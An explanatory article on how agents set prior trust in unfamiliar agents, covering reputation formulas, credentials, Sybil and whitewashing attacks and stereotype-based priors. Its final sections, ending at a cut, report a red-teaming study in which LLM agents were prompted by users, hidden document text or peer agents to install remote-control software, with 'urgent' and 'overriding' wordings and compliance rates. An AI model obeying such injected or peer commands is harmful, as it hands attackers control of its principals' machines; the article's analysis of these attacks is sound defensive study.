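# How AI agents decide how far to trust an unfamiliar agent: prior trust scores, provenance and attestation

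## What a prior trust score is and what it decides

An agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that acts on someone's behalf and can send requests to other programs. In a multi-agent pipeline, several agents, which may have different owners, pass tasks and results to one another. When an agent receives a message from another it has never dealt with, a prior trust score determines how far it relies on the newcomer before it has any behavior to judge by.

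Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent collects quotes for pump seals, and one comes from a selling agent it has never dealt with. The offer is $1,000 cheaper than the usual supplier's, but the seller wants $9,000 in advance. If the purchasing agent accepts, it passes the quote to a second agent that enters the order in the books, and that agent passes it to a third that sends the money. Neither of them checks the seller again, so both rely on the purchasing agent's initial decision about how far to trust it.

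The purchasing agent is the relying agent here, meaning the agent, or the software around it, that must decide whether to trust another. The manufacturer is its principal, the person or organisation that an agent acts for or whose instructions it should follow. A trust score is a number representing how likely an agent is to behave as expected in a given kind of task. An agent's prior trust score is the one it has before the relying agent holds any record of its conduct. Each kind of action has a threshold, the trust score an agent must reach before the relying agent allows that action.

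A prior trust score can be based on several things. The simplest is default trust, which gives every unknown agent the same score without checking anything about it. Provenance takes more work to establish. It covers who built the agent, who runs it, what created it and how it got onto any register that lists it. A credential is a statement about an agent that others can check, digitally signed by a party called the issuer. Remote attestation is hardware-signed evidence of what software a machine is running, and a relying agent can check it from a distance. The score can also be based on experience with other agents that share the newcomer's visible traits.

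### Identity, permission and conduct

"Trust" covers three separate questions: who the agent is, what it is permitted to do, and how likely it is to behave well. A valid signature on the quote may establish that the selling agent acts for a registered company in Rotterdam. The manufacturer's access rules may permit that company to submit quotes but forbid it from reading the stock database. A prior trust score addresses the third question by estimating how likely the seller is to deliver the seals after receiving the $9,000, which neither the signature nor the access rules can establish.

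Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, calls authentication and access control "hard security", and the methods by which a community judges its members' behaviour "soft security". Hard security protects the owner of a resource against people who have no right to it. A customer facing a deceitful seller has the opposite problem, because the seller has the right to make the offer but accepting it is dangerous. Jøsang gives the example of the padlock that web browsers showed for an encrypted connection. Banks taught their customers to look for it, but fraudsters then set up imitation bank sites with encrypted connections, and browsers showed the padlock there too.

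Trust is also limited in scope. In Jøsang's example, Alice may trust Bob to look after her child, and Bob may trust Eric to fix his car, but that gives Alice no reason to trust Eric with her child. Similarly, a selling agent with a long record in pump seals is almost unknown as a seller of medical valves.

### The standard formula

Most of the arithmetic of trust scores goes back to one expression. Let r be the number of good outcomes that the relying agent has on record for some agent, and s the number of bad ones. The trust score is then

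(r + W·a) / (r + s + W)

where a is the base rate, the probability of a good outcome that the relying agent assumes without any evidence, and W is the prior weight. The weight works like a stock of W imaginary past dealings, of which a share a went well. For a newcomer r and s are both zero, W cancels, and the score is simply a. The base rate is therefore the prior trust score, and W fixes how quickly real conduct displaces it.

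*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) introduced the simplest version, (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), for online marketplaces. It is the general formula with a = 0.5 and W = 2. An agent with seven good outcomes and one bad one gets 8/10, or 0.8. The name comes from the beta distribution, a family of curves that show how plausible each possible value of an unknown probability is. With no observations, the curve is flat, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible and the average is 0.5. Feedback can also be fractional, so a half-satisfactory deal can add 0.5 to both r and s.

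*Dirichlet Reputation Systems* (Jøsang and Haller, 2007) extended the scheme to ratings with more than two levels and made the base rate and the weight adjustable. The market's operator chooses the base rate. The operator can set it to the average score of the existing community, so that a newcomer to an honest market starts high, and can then raise it to make entry easier or lower it to make entry harder.

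The same formula can also be derived from subjective logic, a calculus for reasoning with uncertain probabilities. *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, an early statement of the calculus, starts from the idea that beliefs always belong to individuals. In keeping with this, two relying agents can properly hold different priors about the same newcomer. An opinion in subjective logic consists of belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and base rate a, where b + d + u = 1. Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, sets b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W) and u = W/(r + s + W). Substituting these fractions into the expected probability of good behaviour, b + a·u, gives the formula above. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) still presents the calculus with the base rate in the same role, as the probability one assigns without any evidence.

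A newcomer with no failures needs W(t − a)/(1 − t) successes to reach a threshold t, so the number depends on both settings, W and a.

| Base rate a | Prior weight W | Successes to reach 0.8 | Successes to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 60 | 140 |

The same newcomer, with the same conduct, needs three good deals to reach the trust threshold in one system and sixty in another. If the base rate is already at or above the threshold, it needs none. Each failure takes another t/(1 − t) successes to offset, where t is the threshold. That is four successes at a threshold of 0.8 and nine at 0.9.

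There is some disagreement about how large W should be. Jøsang normally sets it to 2, which gives the flat starting curve when a is 0.5. In the lecture slides *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic* (2016), he warns that a larger value makes the score insensitive to new observations and the model inadequate. Jøsang and Haller allow larger values, for instance when a domain expert or another reputation system has supplied real prior information. Some insensitivity may also be useful when an unfamiliar agent can easily stage a few successes.

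But if old ratings fade, a large weight can keep a newcomer's score below the threshold permanently. These systems usually let ratings fade because agents change. Jøsang and Haller multiply the accumulated ratings by a factor in every period before adding the new ones. With a factor of 0.9 and one success per period, the accumulated successes never exceed ten. At a = 0.5 and W = 20, the score then stays below 20/30, or 0.67. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.8 therefore shuts out every such newcomer, possibly without noticing.

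Choosing the base rate is harder than choosing the weight, because there is always a convenient default that may be wrong. With two possible outcomes and no other information, the default is one half. Jøsang gives the example of a patient who walks into a clinic. If the physician has no evidence yet about whether the patient has a particular infection, a base rate of 0.5 would make infection as likely as not. The real rate is normally far lower, and hospital statistics can supply it. For a newly arrived agent, the corresponding figure would be the share of comparable newcomers that proved trustworthy.

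### When a score is high enough

A score decides nothing until somebody compares it with what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the newcomer behaves well, G the gain if it does and L the loss if it does not, and let walking away bring neither. Trusting is worth it on average if

p·G > (1 − p)·L, that is, if p > L/(G + L).

The purchasing agent could gain $1,000 or lose $9,000, so its threshold is 9,000/10,000, or 0.9. At a prior of 0.5, the deal's expected value is $500 minus $4,500, a loss of $4,000. A prior of 0.5 is neutral only when the possible gain and loss are equal. It leads the agent to refuse any deal where the possible loss is larger than the gain, and to accept any deal where it is smaller. The same is true of the default score of 500 out of 1,000 in AgentMesh, Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents.

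If the seller agrees to payment on delivery, the worst case shrinks to, say, $250 in wasted time. The threshold drops to 250/1,250, or 0.2, and the purchasing agent can accept the quote although it has learned nothing new about the seller. Jøsang gives the example of an old, frayed rope hanging from a third-floor window. A sensible person refuses to climb down it in a fire drill but takes it in a real fire. The person's estimate of the rope's strength, which Jøsang calls reliability trust, is the same both times, but their willingness to depend on it, which he calls decision trust, has changed. A prior trust score measures reliability trust. The stakes affect the threshold, so a system that uses one threshold for all actions can't account for differences in what is at stake.

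The rule assumes a relying agent that cares only about averages. A firm that a $9,000 loss would ruin should require a higher score. Jøsang and Lo Presti (2004), in *Analysing the Relationship Between Risk and Trust*, added risk to the decision with a "decision surface", a boundary between the deals a party accepts and those it rejects. In Jøsang's 2007 tutorial version, a party will stake a fraction of its capital equal to p raised to the power λ/G, where λ expresses its caution and G here is a gain factor. With λ at 10,000 and G at 1,000, the party will stake about 35% of its capital on a partner with p = 0.9, but only about 0.1% on a partner with p = 0.5. The function is only an example of a risk attitude, but it shows how quickly a middling prior stops being useful once the relying party fears losses.

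Gain and loss are also estimates, so a dishonest newcomer can manipulate those instead of its own reputation. The sociologist James Coleman's 1990 model similarly makes the decision to trust depend on expected gain and loss. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* applies the model to network marketing and describes recruiters who tell stories that present the downside of recruiting friends and family as a benefit. The recruits then reason correctly from distorted estimates. A selling agent does the same when it falsely persuades a purchasing agent that an advance payment is refundable, and no trust score will reflect this.

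### What a credential adds

Suppose the selling agent now presents a credential. Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which it should move the prior. In the form that Jøsang uses in the 2016 slides, the probability of a hypothesis after a piece of evidence is its base rate times the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the total chance of seeing the evidence at all. Writing this out once for "the agent is good" and once for "the agent is bad", and dividing one by the other, removes the total and leaves a simple multiplication:

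odds after = odds before × (share of good agents that hold the credential / share of bad agents that hold it)

Odds are the probability that an agent is good divided by the probability that it is bad, so a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1. If 95% of good agents hold the credential and 5% of bad ones do, the ratio of those two rates is 19. Seeing the credential then raises even odds to 19 to 1, a probability of 0.95, which clears the purchasing agent's threshold of 0.9. If anybody can issue the credential to themselves, good and bad agents can hold it equally often. In that case the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, so the credential carries no information about conduct, even if its signature is cryptographically sound.

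How far a credential, attestation or registration should move the trust score depends on the share of good agents that have it divided by the share of bad agents that do. If bad agents are keener to get it, and so have it more often, this ratio is below 1 and having it should lower the score.

The result of this calculation depends on the prior. With a prior of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, the same credential gives odds of 19 to 4, or a probability of 0.83, and the purchasing agent should still decline. With a prior of 0.01, or one good agent in a hundred, it gives 0.16. With a ratio of 19, the prior must be at least about 0.32 for the result to reach 0.9.

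The ratio also changes. The 5% of bad agents that get the credential reflects how hard it is for them to get and what they gain from it. Once the credential gives access to $9,000 payments, more of them will get it. If their share rises from 5% to 50%, the ratio falls from 19 to 1.9, and the credential raises even odds to a probability of only 0.66. If an issuer measured its credential's worth before anyone relied on it, the result doesn't apply to the agents that seek it afterwards.

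A missing credential is also evidence. If 95% of good agents and 5% of bad ones hold a credential, an agent without it drops from even odds of being good to odds of 1 to 19, a probability of 0.05. If the credential is new and only 10% of good agents and 0.5% of bad ones hold it, having it multiplies the odds of being good by 20, but lacking it barely changes them because most good agents lack it too.

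Two credentials justify multiplying the odds twice only if each rests on a separate check. Jøsang describes a similar mistake with advice, in which a relying party hears the same opinion from two advisers and counts it twice, not knowing that both got it from a third person. Two certificates are worth about as much as one if their issuers both looked up the same domain name.

The calculation also sorts agents into good and bad, but good agents sometimes fail. If a good seller delivers 98% of the time and a bad one never does, a buyer with a 0.95 probability of facing a good seller has a 0.93 probability of getting the seals. If the good seller delivered 94% of the time, that probability would be 0.89, just short of the threshold.

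### No evidence and mixed evidence

A score of 0.5 can mean that nothing is known about an agent, or that it has failed half the time for years. Jøsang objects to using a bare probability of 0.5 to represent a lack of knowledge, because it asserts that both outcomes are equally likely, which is "very different from ignorance". In slides, Jøsang compares a coin toss with the question of whether Oswald killed Kennedy. One might give a probability of one half for both, but with confidence only for the coin toss.

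In subjective logic, the uncertainty u distinguishes a newcomer from an established agent with a mixed record. A newcomer has u = 1, while an agent with 50 good outcomes and 50 bad ones has u = 0.02 at W = 2. Both score 0.5, so a relying agent that stores only the score cannot tell them apart. After three more successes each, the newcomer's score rises to 0.8 and the established agent's to 0.51.

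*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes software that sits between a team of agents and their shared memory. When two entries contradict each other, the software decides which to keep without asking a language model. Each entry gets a score, by default the plain average of three numbers between 0 and 1: how recent the entry is, how strong its evidence is, and how far the system trusts the agent that wrote it. Evidence from a database record counts 0.90 at full relevance, and an agent's bare claim counts 0.30. If the two entries score within 0.05 of each other, the system keeps both.

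In that scheme, an agent's trust in each subject area is the share of its past entries there that an outside check found correct. An agent with no past entries gets 0.5, which is no great handicap. A newcomer's entry backed by a database record still scores 0.07 higher than an equally recent claim made without evidence by an established agent with a trust of 0.9.

Jlassi and colleagues also ran the system with every agent's trust fixed at 0.5, so that all agents were permanently treated as strangers. On their synthetic benchmark, this version settled 33% of cases, and in 15.5% of those it picked a wrong entry when a right one was available. With trust scores learned from earlier data, the system settled 58% of cases and made the same error in 12.7% of those. The comparison shows the benefit of having a record, but they did not test other starting values.

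For "high-stakes gates", the design replaces the plain share with a more cautious figure, the Wilson 95% lower bound. This 1927 formula gives the low end of the range of true success rates compatible with a record. For an agent that has been right n times out of n, it reduces to n/(n + 3.84). Three correct answers out of three give 0.44, which is lower than the 0.5 the system gives an agent that has never answered anything. A fourth correct answer raises the bound to 0.51, and it takes 16 in a row to reach 0.8 and 35 to reach 0.9.

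For such perfect records, the bound equals the standard formula with a base rate of zero and a weight of 3.84, so the system replaces its neutral prior with a pessimistic one at the gates.

The Wilson formula divides by n, so it has no value for an agent with no record (n = 0). Jlassi and colleagues define the neutral 0.5 for the plain share, but they give no rule for newcomers at the gates and did not test the gates. A programmer who uses 0.5 will let a newcomer through a gate that rejects an agent with three right answers out of three. One who instead extends the curve n/(n + 3.84) to n = 0 will get zero and reject every newcomer. The second approach suits a high-stakes gate better, and newcomers can still build a record on ordinary entries first.

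Two further rules in the design weaken the effect of both good and bad records. Trust drifts back towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days, so an inactive agent does not keep a high score for old successes. A low score also recovers during inactivity, rising from 0.1 to 0.3 after one month and 0.4 after two. Each subject area has its own score, so an agent with a very low score in coding still starts at 0.5 in medicine.

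### Many names and new names

All of this assumes that each identity represents a different party. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities to look like many independent parties. The attack works wherever identities are easy to create and a system counts each one's report as independent evidence.

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. An agent gains from this whenever newcomers get a higher score than its old one and the increase is worth more than what it takes to get a new identity.

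The beta reputation system is exposed to both. Jøsang and Ismail combine feedback from several parties by adding up their good and bad outcomes, explicitly assuming that the reports are independent. Three invented customers who each report one happy purchase can therefore raise a newcomer's score from 0.5 to 0.8. To counter this, they propose discounting each report by the reporter's reputation. In the strict form of this discounting, an unknown reporter has a belief of zero, so its praise adds nothing. That stops purely invented customers, but patient fraudsters can give their identities a real history. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from rating one another and partly from earlier honest sales. The buyer grew suspicious just before the purchase.

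A Sybil attack can also corrupt the base rate. If a market has a hundred honest agents and one attacker registers nine hundred dishonest ones, the right prior for the next arrival falls to 0.1. Anyone who sets the prior to the community's average score would notice the change only after the new agents began to misbehave, and until then those agents could raise the average by rating each other highly.

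Whitewashing turns the prior trust score into a floor, because an agent whose score falls much below it can come back under a new name. A generous prior for newcomers therefore also benefits every agent the system has caught cheating. In the purchasing example, the seller may not even need a new name. At a = 0.5 and W = 2, it reaches 0.9 after eight small honest deals and can then keep the $9,000. Its score falls to 0.82, and it needs nine more successes to get back to 0.9, only one more than it would need under a new name.

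Weighting feedback by the value of the deal, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest, closes part of this gap, because a handful of ten-dollar orders would no longer be enough for a seller to be trusted with a nine-thousand-dollar payment. Lowering the base rate and raising the weight also helps. At a = 0.2 and W = 20, the seller must complete 140 honest deals before the fraud. But an honest newcomer must complete the same 140, and may well go elsewhere. The formula cannot require more deals from the dishonest seller, because before the fraud the two have identical records. Treating them differently requires evidence that is harder for a bad agent to obtain than for a good one.

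## Predicting a stranger's reliability from its traits

An agent with no record still has visible traits, such as a seller's location, prices, range of goods and owner. If earlier sellers with similar traits usually delivered, a relying agent can set the newcomer's starting trust score above one half. If they usually failed to deliver, it can set the score below one half. Researchers call this learned link between traits and conduct a stereotype. Chris Burnett, Timothy Norman and Katia Sycara gave an early account of the method in *Bootstrapping Trust Evaluations Through Stereotypes* (2010).

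The method is meant for populations that change too fast for reputations to form. As Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013) explain in *Stereotypical trust and bias in dynamic multi-agent systems*, a relationship may end before either side has enough experience to judge the other. In a team assembled for a single job, nobody may have a record of anybody, so agents can't ask for references either. Burnett (2011), in *Trust assessment and decision-making in dynamic multi-agent systems*, warns that agents can then find any dealings too risky, and the system breaks down. Player and Griffiths (2018), in *Addressing Concept Drift in Reputation Assessment*, trace the use of stereotypes to "swift trust", a theory of how temporary groups of people manage to work together despite the same problem.

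### How the model learns a prior

After each interaction, the relying agent stores the partner's visible features and the outcome. It periodically turns these records into training data for predicting a partner's trust score from its features. In *Bootstrapping Trust with Partial and Subjective Observability* (Taylor, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017), the trust scores in the training data come from the standard formula with a base rate of 0.5.

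The agent then fits an M5 model tree to the data. The tree sorts cases by one feature after another, using the features that best separate high scores from low ones, and each branch ends in a small regression formula rather than a fixed value. The agent runs a stranger's features through the tree and uses the result as the base rate, in place of 0.5. The prior weight stays at 2, so the stranger's own conduct soon outweighs the prediction. An agent with too little history to build a tree can ask other agents, called witnesses, for predictions from their own stereotypes.

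Suppose the purchasing agent has bought eight times from each of four sellers. The figures are invented.

| Seller | Holds its own stock | Listed for over a year | Replies within a minute | Delivered | Failed | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | yes | no | no | 7 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | no | yes | no | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| D | no | no | yes | 3 | 5 | 0.4 |

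With so few sellers, a single regression formula can replace the tree. The predicted score is 0.4, plus 0.4 if the seller holds its own stock, plus 0.1 if it has been listed for over a year. Quick replies add nothing, because sellers that reply quickly and sellers that reply slowly both average 0.65.

A new seller holds its own stock, joined last week and replies at once. The purchasing agent has never met this combination of traits, but the formula gives the seller a prior of 0.8. A reseller without stock that joined on the same day gets 0.4. To reach the 0.9 threshold for the $9,000 advance, the first seller needs two successful deals and the reseller needs ten. With the neutral default, each would have needed eight. If each instead delivers on only two of its first eight deals, their scores fall to 0.36 and 0.28, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.08.

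The training scores are a problem when agents deal with each other only briefly. If the agent deals with each partner only once, a success gives a training score of 0.67 and a failure 0.33. A type of seller that always delivers therefore gets a prior of 0.67, however many sellers of that type the agent has met, and no newcomer of that type can reach a threshold of 0.8 on its traits alone. Player and Griffiths reduce the problem by adding witnesses' dealings with the same partner to the agent's own before they calculate the training score.

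### Tests in fast-changing populations

Burnett found that the approach helped agents form trust relationships in a simulated society despite high turnover and a changing structure. Taylor and colleagues compared stereotypes with other sources of trust in a simulated marketplace of 20 buyers and 100 sellers over 250 rounds. In each round, every buyer could consult ten random witnesses and bought from the highest-scoring of ten random sellers. Each seller had its own distribution of quality, and a buyer counted a purchase as a success if its value exceeded 0.5.

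Every buyer and seller also had a 5% chance in each round of leaving and being replaced by a new agent, so the average stay was 20 rounds. If the buyers had spread their purchases evenly, a seller would have made about four sales in total in that time. Few buyers could have had much of a record of any particular seller.

Over 50 runs, buyers that combined their own experience with witnesses' reports generally did better than those that used only their own experience. Buyers that also used stereotypes did better still. The advantage from stereotypes should shrink in a stable population. Taylor, Barakat and colleagues point out in *Reputation assessment* that the stereotype has little effect on the score once a buyer has plenty of direct experience with a seller.

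These simulations can favor stereotypes. In Player and Griffiths's test environment, which is based on Burnett's approach, each agent's profile determines both its relevant features and its behavior, so agents with the same relevant features behave alike. The learner still has to distinguish those features from irrelevant ones (three of the nine in their example), but a link between features and behavior always exists. The simulations don't show how often real markets contain such a link. Earlier work, including Burnett's and Taylor's, mainly argued that stereotypes are effective, whereas the 2023 paper *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Stereotypes* examines when they may or may not help.

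Predicting reliability from traits requires conduct to stay the same for long enough to learn from. Player and Griffiths let the conduct of each type of agent drift gradually or jump suddenly, as it might when the network connection at one location fails. A tree trained on older data then misjudges every newcomer from that location. The usual remedy is to use only the most recent dealings, but the right cut-off depends on how quickly conduct changes, which the agent doesn't know in advance. Player and Griffiths instead attached a change detector to each branch of the tree. When the outcomes for one type shift, the agent discards its earlier data on that type and keeps its data on the others. Agents with the detector earned more, and more consistently, than agents with a fixed cut-off.

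### Traits that mislead

A small sample can make an irrelevant trait look important. Suppose an agent has met two reliable and two unreliable sellers, each with ten random yes-or-no features unrelated to reliability. Each feature has a one in eight chance of perfectly separating the reliable sellers from the unreliable ones, and the chance that at least one does is 74%. M5 normally reduces this risk by pruning, which means cutting off branches that contribute too little. But the training scores are only estimates of conduct, so a real difference between types can look like noise and be pruned too. Player and Griffiths therefore changed the algorithm to keep a branch when removing it would not change the error.

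Copying is a more serious problem, because a trait can predict conduct well until dishonest agents adopt it. The model does not account for how much effort or money it takes to acquire a trait. Traits in this literature include prices, profile pictures, items sold and location, and a dishonest seller can imitate several of these with almost no effort or money. In the example above, a seller that falsely claims to hold stock starts at 0.8.

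The tree corrects this only after the purchasing agent has lost money. A seller that cheats once and disappears leaves a training score of 0.33, not zero. Starting from sellers A and B, five such sellers would be needed to bring the average score of sellers that claim to hold stock below 0.5, and the trait would then count against honest sellers that do hold stock too.

Traits offer some protection against whitewashing. A cheat that returns under a new name but with the same traits gets its type's prior instead of the neutral 0.5. How much this helps depends on how hard the traits are to change. Taylor, Barakat and colleagues also list an agent's place in an organisation and its relationships with other agents as possible traits. These should be harder to fake than a profile picture, provided the relying agent can check them. STAGE, a later stereotype system, looks for patterns in how features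 relate to one another, partly to counter whitewashing. But Player and Griffiths, in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Trust and Stereotype Assessment*, object that it needs a very detailed and accurate description of every agent.

### Types that nobody tries

A prior that is too high tends to be corrected, because the relying agent deals with the newcomer and sees the result, but one that is too low may last indefinitely. If the purchasing agent can always find a seller that holds stock, it has no reason to buy from a reseller with a prior of 0.4. It then gathers no more evidence about resellers, even if the low prior rests on only two unlucky partners.

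The same thing can happen without any prejudice against a type. Player and Griffiths point out that once an agent finds a partner that scores above the default for strangers, it keeps returning to that partner. Its history then covers only a few types, but the tree still predicts the reliability of all the others. They call this class imbalance and propose checking whether the history covers the newcomer's type before using the stereotype. The software groups past partners into clusters with similar features, and if the newcomer falls outside every cluster, the agent ignores the tree's prediction.

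In that case the agent can fall back on 0.5 or compare the newcomer with itself, assuming that the newcomer will behave as it does if the two look sufficiently alike. Player and Griffiths tested both additions with Burnett's decision tree, in a population of 20 relying agents and 80 possible partners, each of which had a 10% chance of being replaced each round. The cluster check made the priors more accurate and raised the agents' average earnings, and the two additions together gave the best results overall. A cheat can easily exploit the comparison with oneself, since it only has to look like the honest agent it wants to deceive. The cluster check doesn't make an agent try an unfamiliar type, because a stranger moved from 0.4 to 0.5, for example, still loses to a familiar partner at 0.8.

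Deliberate exploration makes agents try strangers. In the simulation in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006), buyers chose between the best seller they knew and a random unknown one. A buyer expected the unknown seller to be as good as the average of those it had already observed. It chose each option with a probability proportional to e^(R/T), where R is the expected return and T is a "temperature" that falls over time. If a buyer expects a return of 6 from the best seller it knows and 2 from a stranger, it tries the stranger 40% of the time at a temperature of 10, but only 2% of the time at a temperature of 1. Player and Griffiths doubt that self-interested agents would accept the losses from exploring.

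Safeguards can reduce those losses. Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2011), in *Trust decision-making in multi-agent systems*, propose that agents use controls such as monitoring and explicit incentives when trust is low. Burnett's thesis adds that agents can relax the controls as trust grows. In the purchasing example, payment on delivery lowers the threshold to 0.2, so the reseller at 0.4 gets its first order. If the reseller delivers, the purchasing agent gains the evidence that its stereotype lacked. Safeguards seem the most practical remedy because they limit the loss from an unreliable stranger without requiring the agent to predict more accurately which strangers are unreliable.

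Distrust can also change the behavior it is meant to predict. Şensoy (2014), in *Cooperation and trust in the presence of bias*, studied this with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Cooperating can earn a player more points over many rounds because the other player may cooperate in return. But if the other player distrusts its type and always defects, it gets 1 point per round by defecting and nothing by cooperating.

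Şensoy found that one player's bias can inhibit cooperation by giving others an incentive to defect. Even when only one of two players is biased, that bias may determine how much they end up trusting each other. A biased agent can then accurately record bad conduct that its own distrust helped to cause, and more such records will not correct its prior.

### Other agents' opinions

Agents that share their stereotypes can also pass on their biases. Burnett and colleagues' 2013 paper, as summarised by Player and Griffiths, distinguishes perceptual bias, where an agent judges the same outcome differently from other agents, from behavioural bias, where an agent treats some partners differently from others. If a witness has a perceptual bias and rates every reseller too harshly, the relying agent should correct or ignore those ratings. If a seller has a behavioural bias and serves large customers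 well but small ones badly, the large customers' praise is accurate but of little use to a small customer.

Burnett and colleagues report that stereotypes can also help agents detect unwanted biases in the opinions they receive. Comparing ratings by sellers' features can reveal a pattern that no single rating would show. If a witness agrees with the purchasing agent about stockholders but consistently scores resellers 0.3 lower, the difference depends on the type of seller rather than the individual seller. This pattern alone does not establish whether the witness judges resellers unfairly or resellers treat the witness worse.

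Witnesses may also see different traits in the same agent. Taylor and colleagues give the example of two taxi customers who disagree about what counts as suitable suitcase storage. If one tells the other that an unfamiliar taxi has suitable storage, the other may apply the wrong stereotype. Their system, POSSTR, learns to translate the buyer's descriptions into the witness's terms. It pairs the two customers' descriptions of taxis they have both seen, then trains a simple classifier for each trait the witness might report, to predict that trait from the buyer's description. The witness applies its stereotypes to the translated description, and the buyer averages the resulting prior with its own and those of other witnesses.

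In the simulated marketplace, translation made no difference when witnesses could see every seller themselves. When they could recall only traits they had noted in earlier assessments, POSSTR did better than the same system without translation. In the hardest test, buyers concealed the seller's identity, so witnesses had to rely on the buyer's description. Earnings were then much lower without translation but held steady with POSSTR. The method needs some sellers that both the buyer and the witness have observed, and a complete newcomer to the market has none in common with anyone.

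### Roles and references

FIRE, the trust model from Huynh and colleagues' 2006 article, offers two other ways to judge a stranger. One is role-based trust, in which the agent's owner writes the priors by hand. Each rule names the two agents' roles, an aspect of conduct, an expected rating from −1 to +1, and the rule's influence from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, a buyer expects an ordinary seller's quality to be slightly below what was agreed, with a rating of −0.2 and an influence of 0.3. A government seller gets a rating of 0 with an influence of 0.8, and a team-mate with the same owner gets +1 for honesty. If the first two rules both apply to a seller, their weighted average is about −0.05.

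Such rules work from the first day, when a learned model has no data, and they can draw on facts that past dealings would not reveal, such as a shared owner. But they are only as good as the owner's knowledge, they do not improve with experience, and rules based on role give little protection if an agent can claim a role without proof. Microsoft's AgentMesh toolkit also uses hand-set starting scores, based on an agent's origin.

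FIRE's other method, certified reputation, lets the newcomer bring its own references. After each deal, a seller asks its partner for a digitally signed rating and later shows these ratings to prospective buyers. Buyers don't have to search for witnesses, and a seller needs only a few past deals to have ratings to show. In a simulation with 100 sellers and 500 buyers, buyers that relied on their own experience needed more than 100 interactions to reach a reasonable level of benefit. Even then, they did worse than buyers using certified references did after five interactions.

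Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that that comparison assumes honest referees. A valid signature cannot show that the deal took place, so a seller can get accomplices to sign favourable references, or sign them itself under other identities.

Even genuine references tend to overstate a seller's reliability, because the seller chooses which ones to present. A seller that delivers in ten deals out of twenty can show ten perfect ratings. FIRE makes this worse because it measures the reliability of a set of ratings by multiplying a score for the amount of evidence by a score for consistency. Ten ratings of +1 get the maximum consistency score of 1, while the full record of ten ratings of +1 and ten of −1 gets 0.5. If both sets have enough ratings that the difference in amount matters little, the hand-picked set scores about twice as high for reliability as the full record.

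## Whether language models trust other agents by default

The methods described so far calculate a trust score before the relying agent acts, but an agent built on a language model often skips that step. It receives another agent's message as text, alongside its owner's instructions and any documents it has retrieved, and the model decides what to do with it. Without a score, the model's default behavior serves as the prior, which comes partly from training and partly from the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions for a particular application.

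### The Calabria experiment

In *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's response to a harmful request depends on who sends it. They built agents on 18 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and several open models. Each agent could run commands on an isolated test computer, and the harmful request was to install and start a program that would give an outsider remote control of that computer.

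The request came directly from a user, from text hidden in a document that the agent retrieved while answering a user's innocent question, or from a peer agent in the same system.

Of the 18 models, 17 complied at least once when the request came from a user, 15 when it came from a document, and all 18 when it came from a peer. Meta's Llama 4 never obeyed the user or the document but did obey the peer. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, so a model can carry out a command from another agent that it would refuse from a person. If that is right, these models trust a peer enough by default to do almost anything it asks, including handing over control of the computer.

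### How often the models complied

A model counted as vulnerable if it gave in even once. The researchers tried six prompts on each route, up to three times each, so a model had up to 18 chances to fail. A model that gives in to one request in ten has an 85% chance of failing at least once in 18 independent trials. The 100% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often a model obeys a peer.

The paper's detailed results show which prompts worked on which models, across 108 combinations of model and prompt for each route. Each prompt used one of three versions of the command and one of two wordings. The urgent wording pressed the model to act at once, and the overriding wording told it to disregard what it knew and run the command before answering.

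| Wording | From a user | From a document | From a peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 33 of 54 (61%) | 27 of 54 (50%) | 49 of 54 (91%) |
| Overriding | 47 of 54 (87%) | 36 of 54 (67%) | 39 of 54 (72%) |
| Both | 80 of 108 (74%) | 63 of 108 (58%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

Overall, the gap between peers and users is seven percentage points, much smaller than the wording effects. With the urgent wording, models complied far more often with peers, but with the overriding wording they complied more often with users. These rates may overstate how often a single request succeeds, because each combination allowed up to three runs. If the runs were independent, the average chance that one request from a peer succeeds is between 43% and 81%.

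The paper's first version reported lower figures. Of the 17 models it tested, 41.2% obeyed the user, 52.9% the document and 82.4% the peer. Claude 4 Sonnet resisted all three attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and one of the Qwen models resisted the peer. That version used a single prompt with the urgent wording. The later version's results for the same prompt are similar, at 50%, 50% and 83%, so most of the rise to 94.4%, 83.3% and 100% seems to come from giving each model more chances to fail. The document attack succeeded more often than the user attack in the first version but less often in the later one. The peer attack succeeded most often in both, though the table shows that this depends on the wording.

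A few models showed a much larger effect than the average. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 were the most resistant to users, who succeeded in only 6 of 24 combinations, while peers succeeded in 18. For the other 14 models, users succeeded in 74 of 84 combinations and peers in 70. So most models usually obeyed both, and the extra compliance with peers came from the four that most resisted users. Some of that contrast may be chance, since models chosen for resisting best on one test tend to do worse on the next. But a rise from 25% to 75% is hard to explain by chance alone.

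### Trust in peers or obedience to a role

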